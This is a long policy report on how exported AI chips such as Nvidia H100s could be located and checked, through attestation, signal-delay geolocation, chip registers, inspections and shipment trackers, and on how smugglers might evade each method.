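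Common message formats are more developed. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar checks for its network cards and switches. These use an industry standard called SPDM, which the H100 also uses, so in principle one program could check every important part of a server.

Outside verifiers still depend on the chip's maker. When Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, receives a request that includes an Nvidia GPU, it forwards that part to Nvidia's service and includes the answer in its own result. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns an error. A government could run its own verifier, but it would still need Nvidia to supply the reference values and to maintain the revocation list honestly and keep it current.

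### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a holder of a genuine device's key signed a new random number, and that the chip had started with the firmware listed in the report. As long as the key has stayed inside the chip, the signer must be the chip itself. This is a large improvement on a serial number, because a data centre that claims to have 1,000 H100s would have to produce signatures from 1,000 different keys, and one real chip could not stand in for the rest.

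Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that a verified result can contain: the hardware model, a device identifier, the firmware and driver versions, the random number, the status of each certificate, and whether verified start-up and debugging are on. The result has no field for the chip's location, its owner or the work it is doing.

Adding fields would not easily fix these omissions. An H100 has no satellite receiver or other way to sense its location, so it could only sign a location that the operator supplied. Nvidia says that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, and the list of fields is consistent with that. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying a chip's location as an unsolved problem.

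A GPU's reports, like its serial number, don't change when one company sells the GPU to another. Measurements of its firmware also don't show whether it is training a weapons model or sorting photos. Confidential mode makes this harder to find out because it is designed to hide the GPU's work from outsiders.

The list doesn't include the board's serial number either. Export filings and invoices usually identify goods by the numbers on labels, so a regulator would need Nvidia or the server builder to supply a table matching those numbers to the identifiers in the reports. A chip register could hold this table. Without it, an officer could confirm that a genuine H100 had responded but couldn't match it to an invoice.

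A report is also valid only for the moment when the chip signed it. The GPU could be packed for shipping a few hours later. Repeated requests would shorten the time in which a move could go unnoticed, but a missed response might not mean the chip has been moved, since chips also stop responding when they break, when the network fails, or when the owner has no work for them.

Revoking a certificate also has limited effect. If Nvidia revoked the certificate of a smuggled H100, the GPU would fail attestation and a careful customer would refuse to send it confidential data. But Nvidia requires the final "ready" step only in confidential mode, so the chip would still work in ordinary mode for its new owner, who may not need a certificate.

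### If someone copies the key

A chip's signature proves its identity only if the secret key stays in the chip. Researchers with physical access to some server processors have extracted their attestation keys. Extracting a GPU's key in the same way would undermine any tracking system that relied on that GPU's signature.

If a smuggler copied an H100's key onto a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur and shipped the GPU to Shenzhen, the computer could answer every request by signing the new random number and whatever measurements the verifier expected. The certificate would be genuine because Nvidia issued it for that key. Timing the replies would not expose the fraud, since the computer signing them would be in Kuala Lumpur. A register would still list the GPU at its approved address for as long as the computer kept answering. The fraud might be discovered if the real GPU also answered a request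 from somewhere else, but the smuggler would have no reason to let it.

Stealing a key would compromise only one chip, because every H100 has a different key. Somebody who wanted to hide 1,000 GPUs would have to copy 1,000 keys. Confidential computing is more exposed, because a dishonest cloud company might need only one stolen key to deceive every customer who accepts any genuine GPU. A smuggler also needs the chip to survive the key's extraction. Gu and colleagues think that opening a modern GPU's package and probing the connections inside is technically difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. That risk gives some protection when a chip is worth tens of thousands of dollars, but it would give less if someone found a cheap method that left the chip intact.

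Nvidia's remedy would depend on which key the smuggler had copied. An attestation key changes when the measured firmware changes, so Nvidia could make a stolen one useless by releasing new firmware and rejecting reports from the old version. If the smuggler had the device key, an update would not help, because the device key can certify a new attestation key for each version. Nvidia would have to discover the theft and then revoke that chip's certificate.

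## How can a chip's location be checked from signal delay?

In *delay-based location verification*, a trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark server*, sends a chip a request and times its signed reply. A valid signature shows which chip replied, and the reply time can put an upper limit on how far away the chip was, because no signal travels faster than light. People in the US policy debate often call the method ping-based, after the short test messages ("pings") that computers send to check whether another machine is responding.

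Most later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They also considered satellite positioning and network addresses, but thought a chip holder with much to gain could fake either too easily.

### Satellite positions and network addresses

A phone finds its position by comparing the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. In good conditions, GPS is accurate to about 3 metres, far more accurate than any delay-based method. But AI chips have no satellite receiver, and they usually sit deep inside buildings, where the signals are weak or absent.

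Adding a GPS receiver and antenna would not reliably establish a chip's location, because the holder controls everything around the chip. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so anyone with a small transmitter can imitate them and make the receiver calculate a false position. IAPS cites one demonstration that cost about $200, and another in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without triggering any alarms on its instruments.

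Europe's Galileo satellites can authenticate their signals, which makes the signals harder to fake. An unsigned design note with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using these signals as an extra check at data centres near restricted countries, if the owners agree to install antennas. But a chip's holder might still record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another.

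Network addresses are even easier to falsify. Every machine on the internet uses a numerical address, and websites guess a visitor's country from databases that list roughly where each address is in use. A holder in Shenzhen can send a chip's traffic through a computer in Kuala Lumpur so that it arrives from a Malaysian address. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from JPMorgan Chase, Intel and other companies, describes location checks based on these addresses as "easily spoofed".

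### From milliseconds to kilometres

In a delay-based check, the landmark picks a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in attestation, and sends the signature back. The landmark then stops the clock and checks the signature. Tampering with the chip's clock doesn't affect the measured delay, because only the landmark's clock is used.

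Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. If the chip is *d* km from the landmark, the signal has to cover at least 2*d* km, out and back. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds it can cover at most 200*t* km. So 2*d* ≤ 200*t*, which gives

*d* ≤ 100*t*.

IAPS writes the same rule with the one-way time, which makes the distance 200 km for each millisecond.

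Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, receives its reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km of Singapore. That circle includes both Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so the reply time isn't enough to tell which country the chip is in. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there over fibre would take at least about 26 milliseconds. Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is just under 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply in less than about 19 milliseconds would rule out both places.

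Each reply limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, so with several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If a second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, got a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 200 km of that city, which would exclude Jakarta.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds to reach Singapore, the chip is somewhere within 4,000 km. It could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. The holder can also delay a reply on purpose to make a nearby chip look far away. Making a distant chip look near would require a faster route than the formula allows.

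Even chips at their declared locations often reply slowly, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, a reply after 356 milliseconds puts the chip within 35,600 km. That doesn't narrow down the chip's location, because no two places on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 km apart.

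IAPS also used real measurements to test a less extreme case. Messages from a data centre in Tokyo took an average of 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka. A chip with that one-way delay would be within 933 km of Osaka and therefore not in China, although part of North Korea is within that distance. Messages from Shanghai took an average of 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 km that includes both Shanghai and Tokyo. The second result would give an official reason to investigate but would not prove smuggling.

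Computing time also loosens the bound. Every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the radius of the circle. The landmark can't safely subtract the usual signing time, because a holder who found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away than the calculated limit.

Congestion can only add delay, so the shortest of several measurements is the most informative, and the design note suggests taking about 20. In its scheme, the landmark first checks the chip's identity and then times simple pings. A GPU can't usually run this exchange itself, so the server's ordinary processor handles the messages. A dishonest holder could keep that processor in Kuala Lumpur and forward the identity check to a GPU in Shenzhen. The pings would then show only where the processor was. The note says safeguards must stop the processor from using the GPU's credentials remotely, but timing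 the GPU's own signature would be a more direct remedy, even though it gives a looser bound on distance.

### How strict should the limit be?

The limit of 200 km per millisecond applies to glass fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space can approach 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Shenzhen that used such a link for most of the distance could in principle reply to Singapore in a little over 17 milliseconds and pass a 19-millisecond test.

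A regulator could guard against this by assuming the vacuum speed, which changes the formula to *d* ≤ 150*t*. No holder could beat that limit, but more chips in permitted places would fail the check. Tokyo's reply to Osaka, for example, would then give a radius of about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. Based on some experiments with real landmark times, IAPS thinks the check might fail to clear chips in permitted places in more than half of cases.

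Landmarks can also set a tighter limit than 100*t* by pinging each other over known distances to measure how long messages usually take in their region. The design note proposes using these measurements to draw a curve of distance against delay, with about 95% of the observations below it. If local traffic never gets near the speed of light in fibre, the curve gives a smaller circle. But this method assumes that the holder's connection is no better than everyone else's.

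| Assumed limit | Radius for a 10 ms reply | Who could beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 1,500 km | Nobody |
| Light in glass fibre | 1,000 km | A holder with a radio or laser link for most of the route |
| Usual local delays | Often less than 1,000 km | A holder with an unusually fast, direct cable |

Such a cable isn't hard to get, because companies lease *dark fibre*, which is unused cable already in the ground. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Somebody hiding thousands of GPUs could afford that, though according to the design note, the unusual route might show up in other network records. Dark fibre can't defeat the formula based on the speed of light in glass, since the cable is made of glass too.

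Export enforcement only needs evidence that a chip isn't in a restricted country, not its exact position, so IAPS recommends a fixed time limit for replies. A chip passes if it replies within the limit; otherwise, its location remains unverified. Adding delay can't help a smuggler pass this test, though it can help when landmarks are used to estimate a position. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which added delay moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

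### Tests on real chips

A small team demonstrated the method on an Nvidia H100 in 2025. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill of that name, says the builders were "generalist software engineers" who spent a few weeks on it, using only publicly available software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the landmarks were rented Google Cloud servers. Neither account names the team or gives the prototype's accuracy, and Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary". The prototype shows that an H100 can take part in such an exchange without new hardware, but not how well the check would work against a holder who was trying to cheat. Nvidia has since used communication delay in its own monitoring software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification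 tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

The foundation also says that ping-based methods have a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km), and that this is enough for "near perfect" country-level accuracy. That figure is for these methods in general, not for the prototype. Because it is a median, half the errors are larger. An error of 100 km hardly matters in the middle of Australia, but it could make a chip in Gdańsk appear to be in Russia.

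The design note cites similar academic results. One project located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another reached about the same precision in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. According to the note, the borders between permitted and restricted places in East Asia, such as the one between Taiwan and China, would need especially dense coverage.

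More detailed measurements come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, who rented several Nvidia GPUs and checked whether they were where the cloud companies said. For most of the timing they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world:

| Rented machine | Responding landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server with a B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
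| Server with a V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| Server in Sofia, in an earlier test | 30 | Tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km |

The number of landmarks was almost the same for the B200 and the V100, so it doesn't explain the difference in precision. The nearest landmark to the B200 replied in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the chip within a radius of 79 km, while the tightest radius for the V100 was 298 km. A few landmarks close to the chip narrow down its location more than hundreds that are far away. The earlier test in Sofia ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

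The researchers also had to discard one of the 169 landmarks in the B200 test. It reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was much too short for the distance to its registered location, so that location was almost certainly wrong. The operators of an official network would need to confirm where their servers were before using them to locate anything else.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The cloud companies had no reason to interfere with the test, and for the B200 the landmarks timed replies from an open port on the server, not a signature from the GPU. A smuggler who kept a server in the right place and the GPU somewhere else could pass that test.

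### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Two years later, Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the firmware alone would cost under $1 million and the landmarks another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They attribute these figures to the 2024 report, but that report doesn't give this breakdown.

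The figures for the landmarks match an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. The earlier 2024 report assumed several dozen servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these sums "extremely tentative". Renting capacity from cloud companies, as the H100 team did, might lower the cost.

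All these estimates come from people at one think tank that favours the idea, and nobody has tested them by building a full system. Even if they were several times too low, the argument wouldn't change much, because a year of landmarks at $12.5 million would cost about as much as a few hundred H100s, and Nvidia sells chips by the hundred thousand. But the estimates cover only software and servers, not the staff needed to find out why a chip had stopped replying.

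There is less agreement about how long the work would take. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates its feasibility as high, but estimates two to four years and describes the precision as "relatively low". James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia. That may be true of the code, but someone would also have to set up landmarks in the right places and protect the keys.

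### Chips that do not reply

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when much of the alleged diversion has happened. In the Super Micro case, for example, the method could not have located the servers while they were in their boxes.

The chips' later failure to reply might have been informative. If an export licence had required every GPU to answer a landmark within a month of delivery, the dummy servers in the warehouse would have missed the deadline. Company-1 could have said that the servers were still in storage, but this would have become less convincing each month. Such a rule requires a list of the chips that should be replying and someone to investigate those that aren't.

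Honest owners' chips can also fail to respond, for example when they are switched off. Company firewalls block unexpected traffic from outside, so they would stop a landmark's requests until the owner changed the settings. The design note proposes that owners report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. It also suggests repeating the measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, so that a temporary network problem doesn't start an investigation.

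Some data centres have no internet connection, usually for security. For these, the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits. A landmark inside the building could measure the signal delay to the chips over the local network, but an inspector would have to bring it or keep it under seal. Otherwise, the holder could move it along with the chips.

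### Stolen keys and false landmarks

Measuring signal delay locates whichever computer has the chip's secret key, so copying the key to another computer can defeat the check. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, say that someone who holds a GPU might be able to extract its key with specialist equipment, such as an ion beam or a laser microscope.

One proposed remedy is to identify the GPU by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The maker would run the program on each chip before sale, with many different starting numbers, and store the results. Later, a landmark would send the GPU one of those numbers that it had never used before and compare the answer with the stored result. In a test on 24 rented H200s, a single run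 identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

This fingerprint is far from usable, though. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so the landmark would have to subtract the expected running time before calculating a distance. A holder who made the program run just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, which is more than the round trip over fibre between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise a holder could speed up the program, for example by running the chip above its normal clock speed. They also say the fingerprints would need to be tested on far more GPUs, at different temperatures and after the chips had been moved.

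An attacker could also break into a landmark and make it report a short delay for a chip that is far away. IAPS cites research in which an attacker controlling a third of the landmarks moved a machine's apparent location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would help locate smuggled chips more precisely, but Chinese agents could gain physical access to them.

The design note recommends spreading the landmarks across several companies and regions, and using a calculation that still works when some of them report false times. The landmarks could also attest to the software they run. A regulator could set a simple pass-or-fail test that requires fast replies to two or more landmarks near the declared address, so that one compromised server would not be enough to clear a chip. That would be easy in Singapore, which has many data centres that could host landmarks, and harder where the nearest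 suitable building is hundreds of kilometres from the chip.

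## How do registers and inspections work, and how do they compare with remote checks?

A chip's failure to respond to a landmark server is suspicious only if someone knows that the chip should have responded. IAPS therefore suggested in 2024 that regulators combine delay-based checks with a central chip register. Inspectors also need this register, because a dishonest owner can leave missing chips off the data centre's own inventory.

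### What a register would contain

The maker would create a register entry for each chip at the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the main fields: serial number, ownership history, location, declared use, and every transfer between organisations or across borders. Serial numbers are assigned to boards, not chips, so a better entry would also include the number stored in the chip's fuses and the certificate for its device key.

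Storing all this is easy, since ten million entries would fit on a laptop. Keeping them current is harder. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that governments could require producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer. Moves, repairs and scrapping also change the record, and whoever keeps it would want a second source for each report. One workable division of labour is:

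| Event | Who reports it | How to check the report |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Compare it with the foundry's output |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer | See whether the two reports match |
| Move to another building | Owner | Time the chip's replies, or visit |
| Repair | Owner and repair shop | Compare it with the maker's record of returned parts |
| Scrapping | Owner | Have an inspector watch |

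The last row covers owners who report a working chip as broken and then sell it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified decommissioning of broken or obsolete chips, much like the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials.

Repairs would add little paperwork to a register. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs each year. At that rate, a register of a million GPUs would need about 4,500 repair entries a year.

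The replacement rate would also help the register's keeper spot false reports. An owner of 2,000 GPUs should lose about nine a year, so a report of 200 failures would be suspicious. But five replacements a year at one well-run centre is weak evidence for a general rate. GPUs in a hot or badly maintained building might fail much more often, so a high number would justify an inspection before anyone accused the owner of lying.

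### Resales and false entries

A reseller who has sold chips to a smuggler won't want to report the sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a rule that would change this incentive by making the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that goes missing. A reseller who sold 800 GPUs without reporting the sale would still be responsible for all 800, and could transfer that responsibility only by reporting the buyer. The buyer, in turn, would have good reason not to confirm receiving chips that never arrived.

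This works less well when the buyer is part of the scheme. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 would presumably have confirmed every purchase, and a register would still have listed the servers at its address after they had left for China. A smuggler could also make the last recorded holder a shell company with no assets to pay a fine.

Auditors can check register entries against other documents. Avellar and Grunewald suggest taking a random sample of chips and tracing each through contracts, invoices, shipping papers and the receiving warehouse's logs. They rate this as one of the least intrusive ways to check a chip's location, but also the least effective, because smugglers can forge documents or hide behind obscure companies. They think it would catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

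Re-exports are harder to deal with than forged invoices. In June 2025 CNAS proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. A reseller in Malaysia would then have to report a sale to a company in Thailand. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that a register covering re-exports would need a degree of cooperation from resellers and foreign governments that may not be feasible everywhere. Gaps in the register would probably be largest among small resellers, where the risk of diversion is also high.

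A new register would also have to deal with chips already abroad. Makers' sales records could identify each chip's first buyer, and honest owners could report later sales. Someone holding smuggled chips would have no reason to register them, so for several years a missing owner might mean either smuggling or an old sale that nobody had reported yet.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep the register. BIS can punish false reports, but it has little money, and a foreign cloud company may object to the US government having a list of all its hardware. Nvidia could keep the register instead, since it already has the serial numbers and certificates for its own chips, but it would then be policing its customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses an international register and suggests limiting it to certain chips, or to large quantities, to protect individuals'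 privacy. A quantity limit would leave out a student with one graphics card, but smugglers could avoid it by buying in small lots.

### From smuggling to treaties

The idea of an audited chip ledger goes back at least to 2023. Yonadav Shavit proposed one that year in a paper on verifying rules for AI training, to help countries check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald also proposed one that year, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, to help enforce export controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* credits both works.

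*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) develops Shavit's version. Inspectors would name a random sample of a facility's declared chips, and the operator would give them access to check that each one was there. A government could try to evade this by under-reporting a factory's output, running undeclared machines in a declared factory, building a secret factory, or claiming to have melted chips that it had kept. The proposed remedies include inspecting factories, monitoring suppliers' sales of chipmaking machines and materials, and checking that chips reported as destroyed really were.

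Secret factories are the least likely of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that advanced chips are so hard to make that nobody could easily build a plant to produce unregistered "ghost chips" close to the state of the art.

A treaty register would still be a much bigger undertaking than one for export control, which could be limited to controlled chips that have gone abroad and would mainly be used to catch private smugglers. A treaty between the United States and China would have to cover chips inside both countries, including Chinese designs, and the party cheating might be a government with its own customs service and police. But a treaty could give inspectors a right of entry that US officers don't have abroad. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test such methods before an agreement depends on them.

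### How many chips must an inspector check?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that inspectors could probably rely on random audits instead of checking every chip, because a data centre that can train a frontier model needs so many chips that diverting enough for one would leave a large number missing elsewhere.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the registered chips is missing and an inspector picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being present, so the chance that the inspector finds at least one missing chip is about

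1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 5% of the chips on a register are missing and an inspector checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the missing fraction.

| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
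|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of chips in the building hardly affects how many checks are needed, unless it is small. Sixty checks work about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand, but if a site should have 100 chips and five are missing, 45 checks are enough.

Random sampling can easily detect large diversions. Epoch AI counts about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported GPUs as possibly diverted. If those 50,000 had been missing, a random check of seven of the imported chips would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The check would not have shown whether a missing chip was in China or at another of the company's sites.

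The formula assumes that a fake never passes inspection. If replicas fool the inspector half the time, a 5% gap is as hard to find as a 2.5% gap would otherwise be, so the inspector has to check about 120 chips instead of 60.

Errors in the register can make an honest data centre look like a smuggler. If an honest data centre replaced 0.45% of its GPUs in a year and forgot to update the register, an inspector who checked 300 entries would have a 74% chance of finding at least one chip missing. A rule that treated a single missing chip as proof of smuggling would wrongly accuse about three in four such data centres. Inspectors would have to allow for ordinary errors, so they could mistake diversions of well under 1% for such errors.

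### Visiting the data centre

In the on-site inspections that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first sends in its export licence, delivery logs, a map of the racks, a list of serial numbers, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list. They take photographs of the equipment marked with the time and place, copy the matching inventory records, and write a report on any discrepancies.

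Checking the module labels means switching off servers and opening them, which interrupts paying work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then confirming with attestation by a powered-on chip. Before requesting attestation, an inspector in the room can unplug the server's outside connection, which makes it much harder for the server to pass the request to a GPU somewhere else.

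An inspection can be useful even without a good register. If a company has bought 10,000 GPUs and its only address turns out to be a small office, an inspector can see that something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because the people under inspection can otherwise move incriminating objects first. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the point is sound. The danger is slightly different when chips are missing, because the owner needs time to fill the gap with borrowed or fake servers, as the defendants allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Even a day's notice might be enough if the fake servers were already in a nearby warehouse.

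Visits take a lot of skilled labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has raised suspicion. They also propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of them, though no such accreditation exists yet. Companies already do some of their own checks. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would keep verifying shipments at customers' sites, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia knows its products better than any outside auditor, but it also has a commercial interest in not finding that a large customer has cheated.

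### Checking by video

Video lets an auditor inspect a data centre without travelling there. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. In the first, the data centre installs fixed cameras, and the auditor watches a live feed of the racks and asks staff to do unscripted things on camera. In the second, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions, such as "open the third server in that rack" or "hold up this code".

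Nuclear and weapons inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps some in sealed cases that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras with their own cryptographic certificates, placed so that each is in view of another. They couldn't find IAEA-grade cameras on general sale, and the closest commercial model they identified may not record its own position.

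They worry most that an owner could replace the feed with AI-generated video of a full data centre. The certificate guards against this by showing that the pictures came from a particular camera, but a genuine camera can still film a screen or a row of dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded objects, so that a cheat would have to fool several kinds of sensor at once.

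The owner has to install and maintain fixed cameras and let outsiders watch the server room. A video walkthrough needs no installation and takes only a few hours of an employee's time, but it shows the room on only one day, whereas fixed cameras could also record servers leaving. Neither method tests the chips themselves, which would require a signed reply from each chip in the sample. It's not clear how much the video would add once the auditor had those replies.

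Inspections of any kind can miss what has not been declared. IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on facilities that the country had declared, and they missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. Smuggling of registered chips is a little easier to catch, because inspectors can see that a chip is missing from its declared address even if nobody finds where it went. They could miss chips that were never registered, much as the IAEA missed Iraq's programme.

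### Sending the chip back

BIS could have owners send in their chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors to them. Under a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald take from Fist and Grunewald, officials would pick serial numbers at random from the register and tell the owners to ship those chips within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

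The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but it doesn't quite do this on its own, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, but a smuggler could carry the chip to Malaysia by hand and post it from there. The smuggler's main difficulty is getting hold of the chip. Once a few thousand GPUs have gone to buyers across China, recovering the 20 that BIS has named would be slow and expensive.

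For honest owners, Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be slight, because data centres already swap out broken GPUs and a return programme would add only a small fraction to that work. Whether they are right depends on how BIS draws the sample:

- If BIS asked for 300 chips a year from a worldwide stock of a million, that would be 0.03% of them, about a fifteenth of the number that staff replace anyway.
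- If BIS asked for 60 chips from one data centre with 2,000, that would be nearly seven times the usual number of replacements, and the owner would certainly notice.

Removing one module also takes the other seven GPUs in the server out of use for a while. BIS could limit the disruption by lending owners spare chips. In Nvidia's rack-sized Grace Blackwell machines, GPUs share a board with an ordinary processor, so the owner would have to send the whole board.

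The embassies would have more to do than the owners, because they would need secure storage and staff trained to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A visual check would be open to the same label tricks as a warehouse inspection. Testing the device key would be much better, but a GPU module can't run by itself, so each embassy would also need a compatible server.

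### Trackers hidden in shipments

None of these methods follows a chip in transit. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Its sources were two people with direct knowledge of the practice, according to the passage quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

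I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, gives more detail from the same report. Five people in the AI server supply chain said they knew of trackers in Dell and Super Micro shipments containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in one 2024 case they were inside the servers. Some were about the size of a smartphone. Dell said it did not know of any such programme, Super Micro declined to discuss its security practices, and Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

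Nvidia's statement and the Reuters report can both be true, because the trackers described were the government's and were mostly in boxes. Such a tracker has its own radio and power supply, so it can report its position even when the GPU beside it is switched off. But it is easily separated from the GPU. People involved in diversion told Reuters that they search shipments for trackers, and I-Connect007 reports the same. Repacking the servers in plain boxes, as a logistics firm allegedly did for Company-1, would also leave behind any tracker in the original packaging, though its last position might still lead investigators to the warehouse used for repacking.

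Hidden trackers are useful in a criminal investigation when a particular shipment is under suspicion. They would be a poor way to monitor chips in general, because somebody has to hide each one by hand and smugglers soon learn to look for them.

### CSET's comparison

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published the most systematic comparison so far of physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, delay-based checks, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner.

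The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Presumably, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is precise enough, the holder can't easily fake it, and the check can be repeated as needed. Only physical inspections and delay-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods did not meet the security criterion, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

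The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with delay-based verification. For each scenario, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not have more expected detections per dollar than delay-based verification in any scenario.

A rough calculation suggests that remote checks can cover more chips than inspections for the same money. Suppose a visit costs $25,000, an illustrative figure, and covers 60 chips. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for running a network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. That would pay for 500 visits, enough to check 30,000 chips once each. The landmarks could measure the response time of every connected chip within their reach every day, and adding another thousand chips would cost almost nothing.

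The ten million scenarios are combinations of assumptions fed into one model, not observations, so they can only show that the result holds across the ranges the researchers chose. The comparison would be less reliable if, for example, smugglers found a cheap way to copy device keys, because chips that an inspector would find missing would then pass the landmark checks.

Measuring detections per dollar also favours whichever method checks the most chips. If an inspector finds three chips missing from a sample of 60, that counts as three detections, but a competent inspector would investigate further. A full count might reveal hundreds more missing chips, and the inspector could also seize documents or question staff. A model that leaves out this follow-up work will undervalue inspections.

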